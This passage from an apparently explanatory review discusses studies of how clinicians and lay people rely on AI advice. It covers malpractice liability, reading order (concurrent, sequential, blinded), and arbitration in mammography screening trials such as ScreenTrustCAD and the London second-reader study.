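Most of this evidence comes from the United States, where lay juries decide malpractice cases. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 US adults about a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI's treatment advice and whose patient then came to harm. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in the US and extended it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical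 experts they appoint. They analysed answers from 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians.

Participants read about a cancer patient whose doctor chose either the standard dose of chemotherapy or an unusual one, after an AI had recommended one of them. They rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a seven-point scale. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, all three groups rated rejecting the advice as less reasonable than accepting it. US adults gave average ratings of 4.74 for rejecting it and 5.45 for accepting it, and German physicians gave 5.31 and 6.03.

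However, a doctor who rejected that advice also departed from standard care, which could account for the low rating. Comparing doctors who gave the same unusual dose tests the AI's influence better. US adults rated this decision 5.16 if the AI had recommended it and 4.74 if the AI had recommended the standard dose. The gap was larger among German physicians, at roughly three-quarters of a point, but German lay people's ratings showed no clear difference. Expert judgement in court may therefore not remove the pressure to agree with an AI.

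When the AI recommended the unusual dose, participants judged accepting and rejecting the advice about equally reasonable. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that doctors have more legal freedom when an AI's advice departs from standard care. The legal pressure to accept the AI's advice is strongest when it matches what most doctors would do, which is also when the advice is most likely to be right.

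None of these experiments shows that legal risk changes radiologists' decisions. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) tested whether it does on a small scale in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*. Radiologists read 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, first without an AI and then with made-up AI results, 12 of them wrong. In one session, the experimenter told them that the AI's results would stay in the patient's file, and in another that the results would not be saved.

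For the eight healthy patients whom the AI wrongly called abnormal, radiologists ordered follow-up in 51.4% of readings without the AI, 80.5% when they saw its result but thought it would not be kept, and 86.0% when they thought it would be kept. For four cancers that the AI called normal, they missed the cancer in 2.7%, 26.7% and 33.0% of readings in the same three conditions, though the difference between the last two could easily be chance.

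The AI's wrong results had a much larger effect than the permanent record. The analysis included only five radiologists, and the extra false alarms amount to about two readings out of 40. Real lawsuits might well matter more, since Bernstein and colleagues could not expose the radiologists to any legal risk.

In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws that would shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. Depending on their wording, such laws could strengthen the pressure on doctors to agree with the AI, because they would protect a doctor who followed a wrong output but might not protect one who overruled a correct output.

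### Fewer "I don't know" answers

Besides choosing between their own answer and the AI's, reviewers can say that they don't know and ask for more images or a colleague's opinion. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, found that people largely stop saying they don't know when an AI's answer is available.

In five experiments, researchers asked 3,132 members of the public six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that the AI, a language model called Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong, so that following it could not be a sensible way to save effort. In the first experiment, people without the AI declined 36% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6%. In a repeat, the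 figures were 44% and 3%.

A further experiment also recorded accuracy and confidence. Among participants who had no money at stake, access to the AI reduced the share of questions they declined to answer from 17% to 1% and the share they answered correctly from 28% to 10%. Wrong answers therefore rose by 34 percentage points. About half of the increase replaced "I don't know" responses, and the other half replaced right answers. Average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 30 to 76.

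Paying participants for accuracy helped only a little. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared without anyone asking for it, and some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one. Declining a question cost nothing, so they could expect to gain money by answering only if they had a better than even chance of being right. Paid participants who saw the AI's answer declined 7% of the questions, got 14% right, and lost an average of about 6.5 cents per question. Paid participants without the AI declined 39% and lost an average of less than 1 cent per question.

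These participants deferred to the AI far more than the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment did, probably in part because they knew so little about the answers. Under Bayes' rule, someone with almost no evidence of their own should follow any source they believe to be reliable, and nobody had warned the participants that the AI was unreliable. This doesn't justify abandoning answers they had right, but their lack of knowledge makes the result a poor guide to how experts behave in their own field. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that it is also unknown whether an AI that is usually right would reduce how often people decline to answer by as much.

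If radiologists reacted in the same way, their review would be weaker in the cases where it matters most. An unsure radiologist can stop an AI's error by asking for another scan, even without knowing the right answer, but will pass the error on if they adopt the AI's answer and become as confident as the AI appears.

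## Seeing the suggestion from the start or after a first judgement

If an AI's answer can displace a reviewer's own, one remedy is to have reviewers record an answer before they see the AI's. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output beside the image from the start. The other eight first marked each finding as present or absent, then clicked a button to reveal the AI's output and could revise their answers.

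The AI gave each finding a confidence score, and a red triangle also appeared next to the finding's name if the score was 60% or more. The team based the right answers on the labels of 10 to 13 radiologists who read each image independently, and counted a finding as present if at least half of them reported it. The team favoured images on which those radiologists disagreed, which made the task hard but left some of the right answers in doubt.

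### The jump at the flag threshold

When a reader reports a finding that the AI flagged, the flag may have persuaded them, or they may have seen the finding for themselves. The 60% threshold helps separate these explanations. A finding with a score of 59% should be about as visible on the X-ray as one with 61%, but only the second gets a red triangle. If readers report findings much more often just above the threshold than just below it, the triangle is the likely cause, because nothing else should change abruptly there.

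The jump was 24 percentage points in the concurrent group (standard error 3 points) and 11 points in the sequential group (standard error 3 points). The raw shares show a similar pattern. Concurrent readers reported 20% of the findings that scored 55% to 59% and 48% of those that scored 60% to 65%, while sequential readers reported 25% and 40%.

The sequential group's jump is surprising, because these readers made nearly all their diagnoses before they saw a flag. Afterwards they added a flagged finding only 47 times, in about 4% of their judgements on flagged findings. Findings just above the threshold were therefore probably somewhat easier to see than those just below it, and the concurrent group's jump must include some of that difference too. The 13-point gap between the groups is a better estimate of how much more influence flags have when readers see them from the start.

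Across all flagged findings, concurrent readers reported 71% (standard error 3%) and sequential readers 65% (3%). Most of this gap came from findings that did not need urgent care (76% and 65%) rather than critical ones (67% and 65%). The team separated the two groups of findings after seeing the main results, but the pattern would make sense if radiologists looked harder for anything that might kill the animal.

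Whether the extra agreement helped depends on how often the AI was right. The most reliable test uses the findings on which the lead radiologist expected little disagreement among experts. When the AI was right about these, concurrent readers were right 96% of the time (standard error 1%) and sequential readers 94% (1%). When the AI was wrong, concurrent readers were right 62% of the time (2%) and sequential readers 66% (4%), but both this difference and the previous one could be due to chance.

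The table shows what these rates would mean for 10,000 findings if the AI were wrong on 6% of them, its error rate across all findings in the experiment.

| Calculated for 10,000 findings | Concurrent | Sequential |
|---|---|---|
| Only the reader wrong | 376 | 564 |
| Both wrong (joint error) | 228 | 204 |
| Reader's errors in total | 604 | 768 |
| Error consistency (kappa) | 0.34 | 0.25 |

Sequential readers would share 24 fewer errors with the AI but make 188 more errors where the AI was right. As in the earlier invented example, the better order depends on whether the reader's answer is final or someone looks into every disagreement.

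Concurrent readers also agreed more with one another. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among several people, was 0.55 in their group and 0.49 in the sequential group. If two radiologists both see the same AI's output from the start, the second may therefore add less than the hospital expects.

### Holding on to a first answer

The eight sequential readers made 10,560 judgements and revised 70 of them after seeing the AI's output. They changed their minds in about 5% of the cases where they had disagreed with it.

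By keeping their first answers when the AI disagreed, the readers mostly kept errors that it could have corrected. The AI was more accurate than they were, at 94% compared with 90%, and their final answers differed from the AI's on 11% of findings. A finding is either present or absent, so exactly one of the two was right in each disagreement. The AI's four-point lead therefore means that it was right in roughly two-thirds of the disagreements.

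A first judgement can thus also become an anchor. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people find it tiring to reopen a finished diagnosis and unpleasant to reverse one. Many of the sequential readers spent little time on the AI's output after revealing it. The sequential group called it useful for 17% of the images, compared with 36% in the concurrent group, and gave it much lower ratings for speeding up their work, although both groups averaged just over three minutes per image.

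Other reviewers have been more willing to change their answers. For example, the medical professionals in Cabitza's pooled studies switched to the AI's answer in 28% of disagreements. The veterinary radiologists had to record 33 answers for each image, and each answer stood unless they went back and changed it, so it was easy to leave their answers as they were.

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI support in medical emergencies, also found that people tend to keep their first answers. Participants watched patient scenarios against a countdown clock, and in some scenarios a recommendation appeared partway through. In 51 instances, a participant chose a wrong answer and kept it after a correct recommendation appeared. Participants switched from a wrong answer to the right one in only 15 instances. Wrong recommendations led to just two switches to a wrong answer. However,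 participants chose whether to answer before the recommendation appeared, and those who answered early may have been the most confident.

The order may also have affected when the veterinary radiologists wanted a second opinion. For each finding, they could say that they would ask a colleague for one. When they reported something that the AI had not flagged, concurrent readers wanted a second opinion in 11% of cases (standard error 4%) and sequential readers in 6% (standard error 3%). When reader and AI both reported a finding, the rates were 1% for concurrent readers and 3% for sequential readers. These differences are uncertain, partly because some radiologists never asked for a second opinion. If they are real, showing the AI's output early makes radiologists seek more second opinions when they report something the AI did not, and fewer when the AI reports it too. False alarms that reader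 and AI share may then go uncaught.

### Experiments with lay participants

Most researchers who measure reliance show people the advice only after a first judgement, a design that *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) calls the judge-advisor system. Far fewer experiments compare this order with showing the advice from the start, and those with members of the public have produced conflicting results about which order is better.

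The clearest result in favour of judging first comes from Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*. They recruited 1,156 people online to predict whether defendants would miss court or be rearrested before trial, and 732 to predict whether borrowers would default on a loan. Each participant estimated the risk for 40 people. Some worked alone, some saw an algorithm's risk score from the start, and some made a prediction, saw the score, and predicted again. Green and Chen scored each prediction as

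score = 1 − (predicted probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so a perfect prediction scores 1.

| Average score | Defendants | Borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| People without the risk score | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Concurrent order | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Sequential order, first prediction | 0.772 | 0.799 |
| Sequential order, final prediction | 0.782 | 0.813 |
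| Algorithm alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

The sequential order gave the most accurate final predictions in both tasks, though its lead over the concurrent order was small (p = 0.041 for defendants and 0.019 for borrowers). Participants in the sequential order moved their predictions towards the algorithm's score about as far when the score was poor as when it was good, so the lead did not come from telling good advice from bad.

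Green and Chen also found that participants tended to give Black defendants higher scores than the algorithm did, and white defendants lower ones. The gap between these two deviations averaged 2.3 percentage points in the concurrent order and 0.6 in the sequential order.

*The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, 2021) found no gain in accuracy from making a first judgement in a very similar task. Its 531 participants predicted whether offenders in Pennsylvania would be rearrested within three years. Their final predictions were right 57.4% of the time when they saw an algorithm's estimate from the start and 57.6% of the time when they saw it after making a first prediction.

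The team had expected concurrent participants to anchor on the algorithm and end up closer to it. Instead, the sequential group's final estimates were closer, at an average distance of 13.3 percentage points compared with 16.1. The researchers conclude that participants did not anchor on the algorithm, in the sense that seeing its estimate first gave it no more influence than seeing it later. But the sequential group's first estimates were 18.8 points away on average, so the algorithm seems to have drawn both groups closer, the sequential group by about twice as much.

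One possible reason is that people who are asked for a second estimate think they ought to change something. Participants who saw the algorithm's prediction after making a first estimate said they had revised 59% of their estimates because of it, compared with 36% for those who saw it from the start. But their yes-or-no predictions did not match the algorithm's more often than the other group's did.

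The results look different when researchers count only the cases where the AI was wrong. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient for three out of four meals. On the meals it got wrong, people picked the right ingredient 49% of the time when working alone, but only 8% of the time when they saw the suggestion immediately. Three designs that made people think before using the suggestion raised this to 27%.

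Only one of those designs asked people to decide before seeing the suggestion. Another made them wait 30 seconds for it, and the third showed it only on request. Buçinca and colleagues pooled the three and found no significant differences among them, so the experiment cannot show the effect of deciding first alone. Later papers, including *Who Goes First?*, cite the experiment as evidence for deciding first, but the pooled figures are not enough to support that claim.

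Overall accuracy across all meals was almost the same with the three designs (57%) as with immediate suggestions (56%). People using the three designs resisted more of the wrong suggestions, so they must have used fewer of the right ones. The averages imply that when the AI was right, they picked the right ingredient about 67% of the time, compared with 72% for people who saw the suggestion immediately.

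Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tracked people's answers before and after they saw wrong advice. They gave 150 people in Spain three invented criminal cases, with witness statements that pointed towards either guilt or innocence. Participants rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI gave the right answer in the first two cases and the wrong one in the third. One group gave a verdict and then saw the AI's assessment, which they could confirm or change. The other group did these steps in the opposite order.

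In the third case, the AI's assessment was wrong. Of the people who had not yet seen it, 66% gave the right verdict, compared with 37% of those who had just seen it. Once the first group had also seen the assessment, only 43% of their answers were right. The other group got 34% right at the same step, and chance could explain the difference between 43% and 34%.

Few people adopted the AI's wrong answer. Of the 74 who judged first, 10 ended with it and 32 chose "medium", which also counted as wrong. So most of the people the AI misled moved to the middle of the scale. A court that compared their answers with the AI's would still notice a disagreement.

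In a second experiment, Agudo and colleagues gave 260 people nine cases with even plainer evidence. First judgements were again more accurate than judgements made after wrong advice. But when participants confirmed or changed the AI's assessment, the groups did equally badly, with only about 30% of each giving the right answer in all three cases that the AI got wrong.

### Why the results disagree

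Much of the disagreement probably comes from how people entered their final answer. The veterinary radiologists' own diagnoses stayed on the screen unless they changed them, so their first answer was the default. Agudo's participants started from the AI's assessment, which they had to confirm or change even if they had already given a verdict. Green and Chen's participants had to predict again, which favoured neither answer. An institution may lose most of the benefit of asking for a first judgement if it then shows reviewers a button to approve the AI's output.

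The results also depend on the mix of cases. The algorithms in the two risk experiments were more accurate than most participants, so people who moved closer to them usually improved. Agudo's results on wrong advice exclude this benefit by design. An order can therefore have good average results across all cases and still do little to stop the AI's errors.

That does not explain why Green and Chen found a gain and Fogliato and colleagues did not, since both teams studied predictions of rearrest. Practice may be the reason. Fogliato and colleagues began their Pennsylvania experiment with 14 cases in which participants learned the true outcome, so participants may have had less left to learn from the algorithm. The experiment also used a very strict threshold for statistical significance (0.001), which neither of Green and Chen's differences would have passed.

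The experiments also have limits. The Pennsylvania participants spent a median of 10 seconds on each assessment, and none of the lay participants faced consequences beyond a small bonus. The veterinary radiologists were experts at their task, but there were only 19 of them. The team also did not measure how well each group read images without the AI, so a small difference in skill between the groups could look like an effect of when they saw the AI's output.

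### Second-reader software in radiology

Radiologists have used the sequential order for decades, because much of the older computer-aided detection (CAD) software was a second reader, designed for use after they had read the images unaided. According to *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography*, many approved AI products still work this way.

The main argument for concurrent use is speed. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, describes comparisons in which radiologists searched chest CT scans for nodules, small spots that may be early cancers. In several comparisons, radiologists finished sooner with concurrent CAD than with CAD as a second reader, and performed only slightly worse. The guide adds that such comparisons are few and their results vary. They also mostly measured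 average performance, so we can learn little from them about how often radiologists missed the nodules that the software had missed.

A larger body of research covers each order separately. *The Added Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Physicians’ Performance* reviewed 38 studies of chest X-rays and CT scans, split about evenly between the two orders. Comparing the two groups' average results would be misleading, because the studies also differ in their software, readers and diseases.

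The FDA's guidance bases the test design on whether radiologists will see the software's output from the start (concurrent use) or only after reading the image unaided (sequential use). A good result for one is weak evidence for the other, because only sequential use requires every radiologist to search the whole image unaided.

Clinics may not follow the reading order that the makers tested. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a 2026 review of software for lung nodules, lists an FDA-cleared system intended as a second reader. The system automatically sends its marks to the hospital's image archive, where radiologists can view them alongside the scan. Unless the viewing software hides the marks at first, whether radiologists judge the scan before looking at the marks depends on their habits.

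A hospital could also let readers add findings after they see the software's marks, but not withdraw a finding merely because the software left it unmarked. Of the veterinary radiologists' 70 revisions, 18 were withdrawals of this kind. The rule would protect correct first detections from the software's omissions, but readers could still add false findings that the software had marked.

### The first judgement and the final one

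In sequential reading, the final judgement can depend on the AI as heavily as in concurrent reading, or more heavily, as in the Pennsylvania estimates. An institution that records only the final judgement therefore discards the first, which is more independent. In the invented example of 1,000 cases, the number of errors that a comparison with the AI cannot detect would then rise from 35 to 60.

The first judgement can serve as a check only if the software locks it before revealing the AI's answer and someone acts on any disagreement between the two. Agudo and colleagues suggest giving this job to a third person or a committee, because a reviewer who has just seen the AI's answer is no longer well placed to resolve the disagreement. With these steps, sequential reading is close to blinded reading with arbitration.

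Even a locked first judgement is not fully independent if the reviewer has seen the AI's answers to earlier cases. In Green and Chen's experiment, people who predicted before seeing the algorithm's score for each case made better first predictions than people who never saw the algorithm. For borrowers, the improvement appeared right after the first case. The first predictions already showed about 70% of the group's total gain for defendants and 75% for borrowers. The participants had apparently learned from the algorithm how to recognise risky people.

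This kind of learning makes reviewers more accurate when the AI is good, but they can also learn the AI's mistakes, as in the drift towards dengue that von Felten and colleagues observed. Hiding the AI's answer to the current case cannot undo such a drift.

Another way to protect people's judgement is never to show them the AI's answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this on 122 questions about which an AI had low confidence, 76 of which it got wrong. People who saw the AI's answers did much better than unaided people on the questions it got right, but no better on those it got wrong. People who solved smaller parts of a question without seeing the AI's answers did not show this pattern.

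A first judgement is also less useful if the reviewer puts little effort into it. In the Pennsylvania experiment, only the final predictions in the sequential order counted towards participants' pay, but the researchers did not tell participants this because they wanted equal effort on both answers. A radiologist in a busy clinic knows that the final report is the one that counts and that the AI's answer is available with one click, and so may put less effort into the first judgement.

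## Separate readings by human and AI, with disagreements settled afterwards

Blinded reading goes further than recording a first judgement, because the reviewer never sees the AI's answer to the case. If the two answers match, that answer stands; otherwise, the case goes to arbitration.

Screening programmes differ in which mammograms they arbitrate. Of the two London centres studied in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026), one arbitrated only disagreements, while the other arbitrated every mammogram that at least one reader wanted to recall. Neither re-examined mammograms that both readers had cleared. In some programmes, the second reader can see the first reader's decision, as at Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm (*AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast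 cancer screening*).

The final decision can still depend on the AI, because arbitrators usually see its output. When the human and the AI make the same mistake because a case is hard for both, there is no disagreement to send to an arbitrator.

### Who saw what in the ScreenTrustCAD trial

*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports ScreenTrustCAD, a trial of blinded reading in ordinary screening that included 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing each other's verdict or that of the third reader, Lunit's AI system Insight MMG.

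If any of the three flagged a mammogram, two radiologists held a consensus discussion about it. No one saw the AI's output until this discussion. The output included a score for the whole examination and an outline around each suspicious spot. The same 11 radiologists did the first readings and the discussions, so they regularly saw the AI's output for other women's mammograms. They may have learned what to look for from this output, as participants in the sequential experiments did.

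The discussions led to 269 cancer diagnoses. The two radiologists together had flagged 250 of these cancers, while the first radiologist and the AI together had flagged 261. In 19 cases only the AI had flagged the mammogram, and it had marked the right spot in all of them.

The trial could not measure how many cancers all three readers missed. They agreed that 49,579 mammograms were normal, and the women screened had no further tests. Dembrower and colleagues planned a later follow-up, which should reveal some of the missed cancers when they cause symptoms.

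### Flags from the AI and flags from colleagues

In *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues later analysed data from 54,991 women in the trial to see how the consensus radiologists responded to flags from different readers.

| Who flagged the mammogram | Women flagged | Women recalled | Cancers found | Cancers as a share of recalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
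| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4% |
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22% |
| Both radiologists, but not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5% |
| One radiologist and the AI | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25% |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34.2% |

When only the AI had flagged a case, the consensus radiologists acted on the flag about a third as often as when only a colleague had. When they did act on the AI's flag, they were more than six times as likely to find cancer as when they acted on a colleague's. This looks like under-reliance on the AI, because they seem to have required much stronger signs of cancer before acting on its flags.

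They also appear to have given little weight to the AI's low scores, which were on the screen during these discussions. They recalled 623 women whom one or both radiologists had flagged but the AI had not, and found 18 cancers, or about one for every 35 recalls.

The shares of recalls that turned out to be cancer do not prove under-reliance, because they are averages. If most of the flags raised only by the AI were obvious false alarms and a few were striking cancers, radiologists who held every flag to the same standard would recall few of these women and find cancer in many of those they recalled. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that senior readers in the GEMINI study took an extra look at 1,345 mammograms because of the AI's flags. They recalled 55 women (4%) and found 11 cancers, which is 20% of recalls and close to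 the 21.9% in the centre's routine screening. A low recall rate after AI flags therefore need not mean that readers distrust the AI.

The number of cancers per flag is stronger evidence. In Stockholm, 1.0% of the cases flagged only by the AI led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with 0.5% of those flagged only by one radiologist, even though the consensus radiologists followed up far fewer of the AI's flags. The AI's flags therefore deserved at least as much attention as the radiologists' flags. It is still unknown how many cancers remained among the 1,800 women whose AI flags the radiologists dismissed.

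The consensus radiologists may also have dismissed the AI's flags for reasons other than distrust. When only the AI had flagged a mammogram, they knew that two colleagues had found nothing, and Dembrower and colleagues suggest that this nudged them towards a negative decision. A radiologist who had flagged a mammogram could also join the discussion and defend the flag, while nobody had a similar stake in the AI's. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that the researchers also raised the possibility that the signs on these mammograms were less obvious to people.

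Hiding where a flag came from can help to separate these explanations. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists reviewed marks that either an AI or another radiologist had made on the mammograms of 220 women. They corrected 19.1% of the first reader's errors when they knew the source, compared with 13.6% when they did not. Their odds of reaching the right answer after a wrong first reading were also about twice as high when the AI had done that reading. Knowing the source therefore seems to matter, though the AI's errors may also have been easier to recognise, since many were marks on harmless calcium deposits.

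### Cancers that arbitrators overruled

The London study had the follow-up data that the Stockholm trial still lacked. Warren and colleagues used old mammograms from 45,602 women and knew which of them had been diagnosed with cancer in the following 39 months. They combined the first reader's original verdict with that of a Google AI built later, so neither could have influenced the other. Pairs of readers then arbitrated under each centre's usual rules, seeing the AI's boxes on the images and the human verdict on paper. For comparison, they also arbitrated the verdicts of the original two human readers.

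The table shows the share of cancers that at least one of the two readers flagged before arbitration and the share for which arbitration ended in a recall.

| When doctors found the cancer | Two humans, before | Two humans, after | Human and AI, before | Human and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At this screening (352 women) | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Between screenings (136) | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
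| At the next screening (235) | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |

With the AI as second reader, the pair flagged more than twice as many of the cancers that doctors had found only later. Arbitration removed most of this advantage. The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer, including 80 whose cancers the original screening had missed. A human arbitrator is likely to have trouble seeing the same cancers as the first human reader, and so may dismiss the finds that make an AI useful as a second reader.

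Some of these decisions were reasonable. The team knew where the tumour was in 84 of the 93 women, and in 36 of those 84 the AI had not marked it correctly. Arbitrators also correctly overruled 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false alarms. When they overruled the AI, about 1 in 26 of the women had cancer. The AI drew boxes around suspicious spots but did not show why it had flagged them.

Readers could compare many of the mammograms with earlier ones, which the AI did not use. Earlier images usually help an arbitrator, but three-quarters of the 93 women had them, compared with about half of all women whose cases went to arbitration in the AI arm. Warren and colleagues suggest that seeing no change may have falsely reassured the readers. They also suggest recalling women without arbitration when the AI is very confident, which would catch some of these cancers but remove the human check on those flags.

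### The hybrid confirmation tree

A vote can also settle disagreements. In the hybrid confirmation tree, a person and an AI judge a case separately, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) compared this procedure with showing people the AI's advice and letting them decide.

They used ten existing datasets, with more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, classifying growths found during colonoscopy, spotting deepfakes and fake hotel reviews, and predicting rearrest. For each case, they combined the AI's answer with every pair of people who had judged that case unaided. Hospital arbitrators usually see the AI's output, but these tie-breakers therefore did not, nor did they know there was a disagreement to settle.

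The tree was more accurate than advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). The difference ranged from 0.2 points for beer reviews to 6.6 for fake hotel reviews. The tree was also more accurate than advice that came with an explanation in 11 of 16 comparisons. It was less accurate in three, all on the hotel reviews, where unaided people were right only 51% of the time and so made poor tie-breakers.

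Berger and colleagues explain the lead with two formulas. Here p is a person's accuracy, a is the AI's accuracy, H is how often people adopt the AI's answer when it is right and they are wrong, and F is how often they adopt it when it is wrong and they are right:

accuracy of the tree = p × a + p × (1 − a) × p + (1 − p) × a × p

accuracy with advice = p × a + p × (1 − a) × (1 − F) + (1 − p) × a × H

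In both formulas, the first term covers cases where the person and the AI are both right, the second covers cases where only the person is right, and the third covers cases where only the AI is right. The formulas assume that everyone is equally accurate, that people and the AI make errors independently, and that people keep an answer when the AI agrees with it.

Suppose people are right 80% of the time and the AI 90%. In the ten datasets, people adopted correct advice in 34% of disagreements and incorrect advice in 20%, so the example uses H = 0.34 and F = 0.20.

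| Calculated for 1,000 cases | Cases | Right with the tree | Right with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person and AI both right | 720 | 720 | 720 |
| Only the person right | 80 | 64 | 64 |
| Only the AI right | 180 | 144 | 61 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 928 | 845 |

The whole difference comes from cases where only the AI is right. A fresh tie-breaker usually gets these cases right, while people who have just given a wrong answer tend to keep it.

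To find out why people use advice poorly, Berger and colleagues treat accepting it as a signal detection problem, in which right advice is the signal and wrong advice is noise. Two quantities describe the person:

discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

response bias: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so a rate of 50% becomes 0. A d′ of 0 means people accept wrong advice as often as right advice, and a positive c means they tend to reject advice of either kind. In the example, z(H) is −0.41 and z(F) is −0.84, so d′ is 0.43 and c is 0.63, which means these people are poor at telling right advice from wrong and reluctant to take either.

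Encouraging them to trust the AI more would help only up to a point. If they always accepted its answer, they would be right on 900 cases, compared with 928 with the tree. Even with the best possible bias, they would need a d′ of about 1.5 to match the tree. Across the real datasets and subgroups, the model correctly predicted whether the tree or advice would do better in 37 of 41 comparisons.

### When the AI is wrong

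Human review exists to catch the AI's errors, but when the AI was wrong, the tree was about 12 points less accurate than people with advice and 17 points less accurate than people working alone. The tree was still more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time, and in those cases it was 10 points more accurate than people with advice.

The voting rule explains much of the loss. When the AI is wrong, the tree reaches the right answer only if both people are right. Suppose that people working alone are right on 60% of the cases the AI gets wrong, and that their answers on those cases are independent. The tree would then be right on 36% of them. People who stick to a right answer 80% of the time when the AI contradicts it would be right on 48%. The tree would do 12 points worse, even though nobody in it has seen the AI's answer.

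The loss is worse when the same cases are hard for both the AI and people. Tie-breakers gave the right answer in 71% of disagreements where the AI was right but only 47% of those where it was wrong. The AI cannot have influenced them, because they judged every case unaided. If anything, the cases the AI got wrong should have been easier for people, since the first person had already got them right. Whatever misled the AI about these cases probably also misled many people.

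The first judgements show the same pattern. The AI was wrong in 23% of all cases, and the first person correctly disagreed with it in 13%. In another 21%, the AI was right and the first person was wrong. People working alone were thus wrong in 43% of the cases the AI got wrong and 27% of those it got right. Both figures are rough averages over very different tasks.

Some of the AI's errors were "unsure" answers rather than wrong advice. In the news headline dataset, ChatGPT was unsure about 65% of the true headlines, and Berger and colleagues counted each "unsure" as a wrong answer. In the tree, each of these answers became a vote against a true headline. In the advice condition, people only read that the AI could not tell, which is much easier to ignore.

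The comparison also favours advice because in six of the ten datasets the advised people had already judged the same cases alone. They did this just before seeing the advice in the rearrest dataset, the deepfake dataset and one skin cancer dataset, in an earlier phase in the other skin cancer dataset, and at least two weeks earlier in the two colonoscopy datasets. People saw the AI's answer from the start only in the two product review datasets, the hotel review dataset and the headline dataset.

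When the AI's advice was wrong and people disagreed with it, they rejected it 80% of the time, partly because people tend to hold on to a first answer. They might have resisted it less if they had seen it from the start. Even though they answered first, people with advice were about 5 points less accurate than people working alone on the cases the AI got wrong.

An institution could therefore keep the separate readings but change how it settles disagreements. In the earlier invented example of 1,000 cases, an unaided reviewer disagrees with the AI on 65 of its 100 errors. A tie-breaker who is also right on 65% of the AI's errors, independently of the first reviewer, would correct about 42 of those 65. Discussing the case, consulting an earlier image or running a further test might correct more. The reviewer agrees with the AI on the other 35 errors, so no form of arbitration can correct them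 unless the institution also checks some of the cases where the two agree.

### Mistakes shared without any influence

Mammography shows more directly how often experts and AI struggle with the same cases. Of the 723 women with cancer in the London study, the first reader and the AI both cleared about 250, or 35%. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested the same version of the AI on a larger set of British mammograms, where the first reader detected 43.7% of cancers and the AI 54.1%. If these rates held in London and the errors were independent, both would have missed only 26% of the cancers. The higher observed figure is plausible because many of the cancers appeared up to three years after the mammogram and may have been faint or invisible on it.

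The overlap between AI and human errors appeared smaller in German screening. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) followed 15,356 women. Two radiologists and an AI called Transpara read each woman's mammograms separately. The programme found 115 cancers, of which the AI had missed 13 and each radiologist had missed 27 on average. If their errors were independent, the AI and a given radiologist would both have missed about three cancers, but they both missed four or five. This figure understates the overlap because the 115 do not include cancers that all three readers missed.

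The German readers and the AI tended to miss different kinds of cancer. All nine invasive cancers that only the AI flagged were a slow-growing type. Of the 13 that the AI missed, four were triple-negative, an aggressive type, and at least one radiologist had flagged each of them. The AI's misses could therefore be more dangerous than its overall detection rate suggests.

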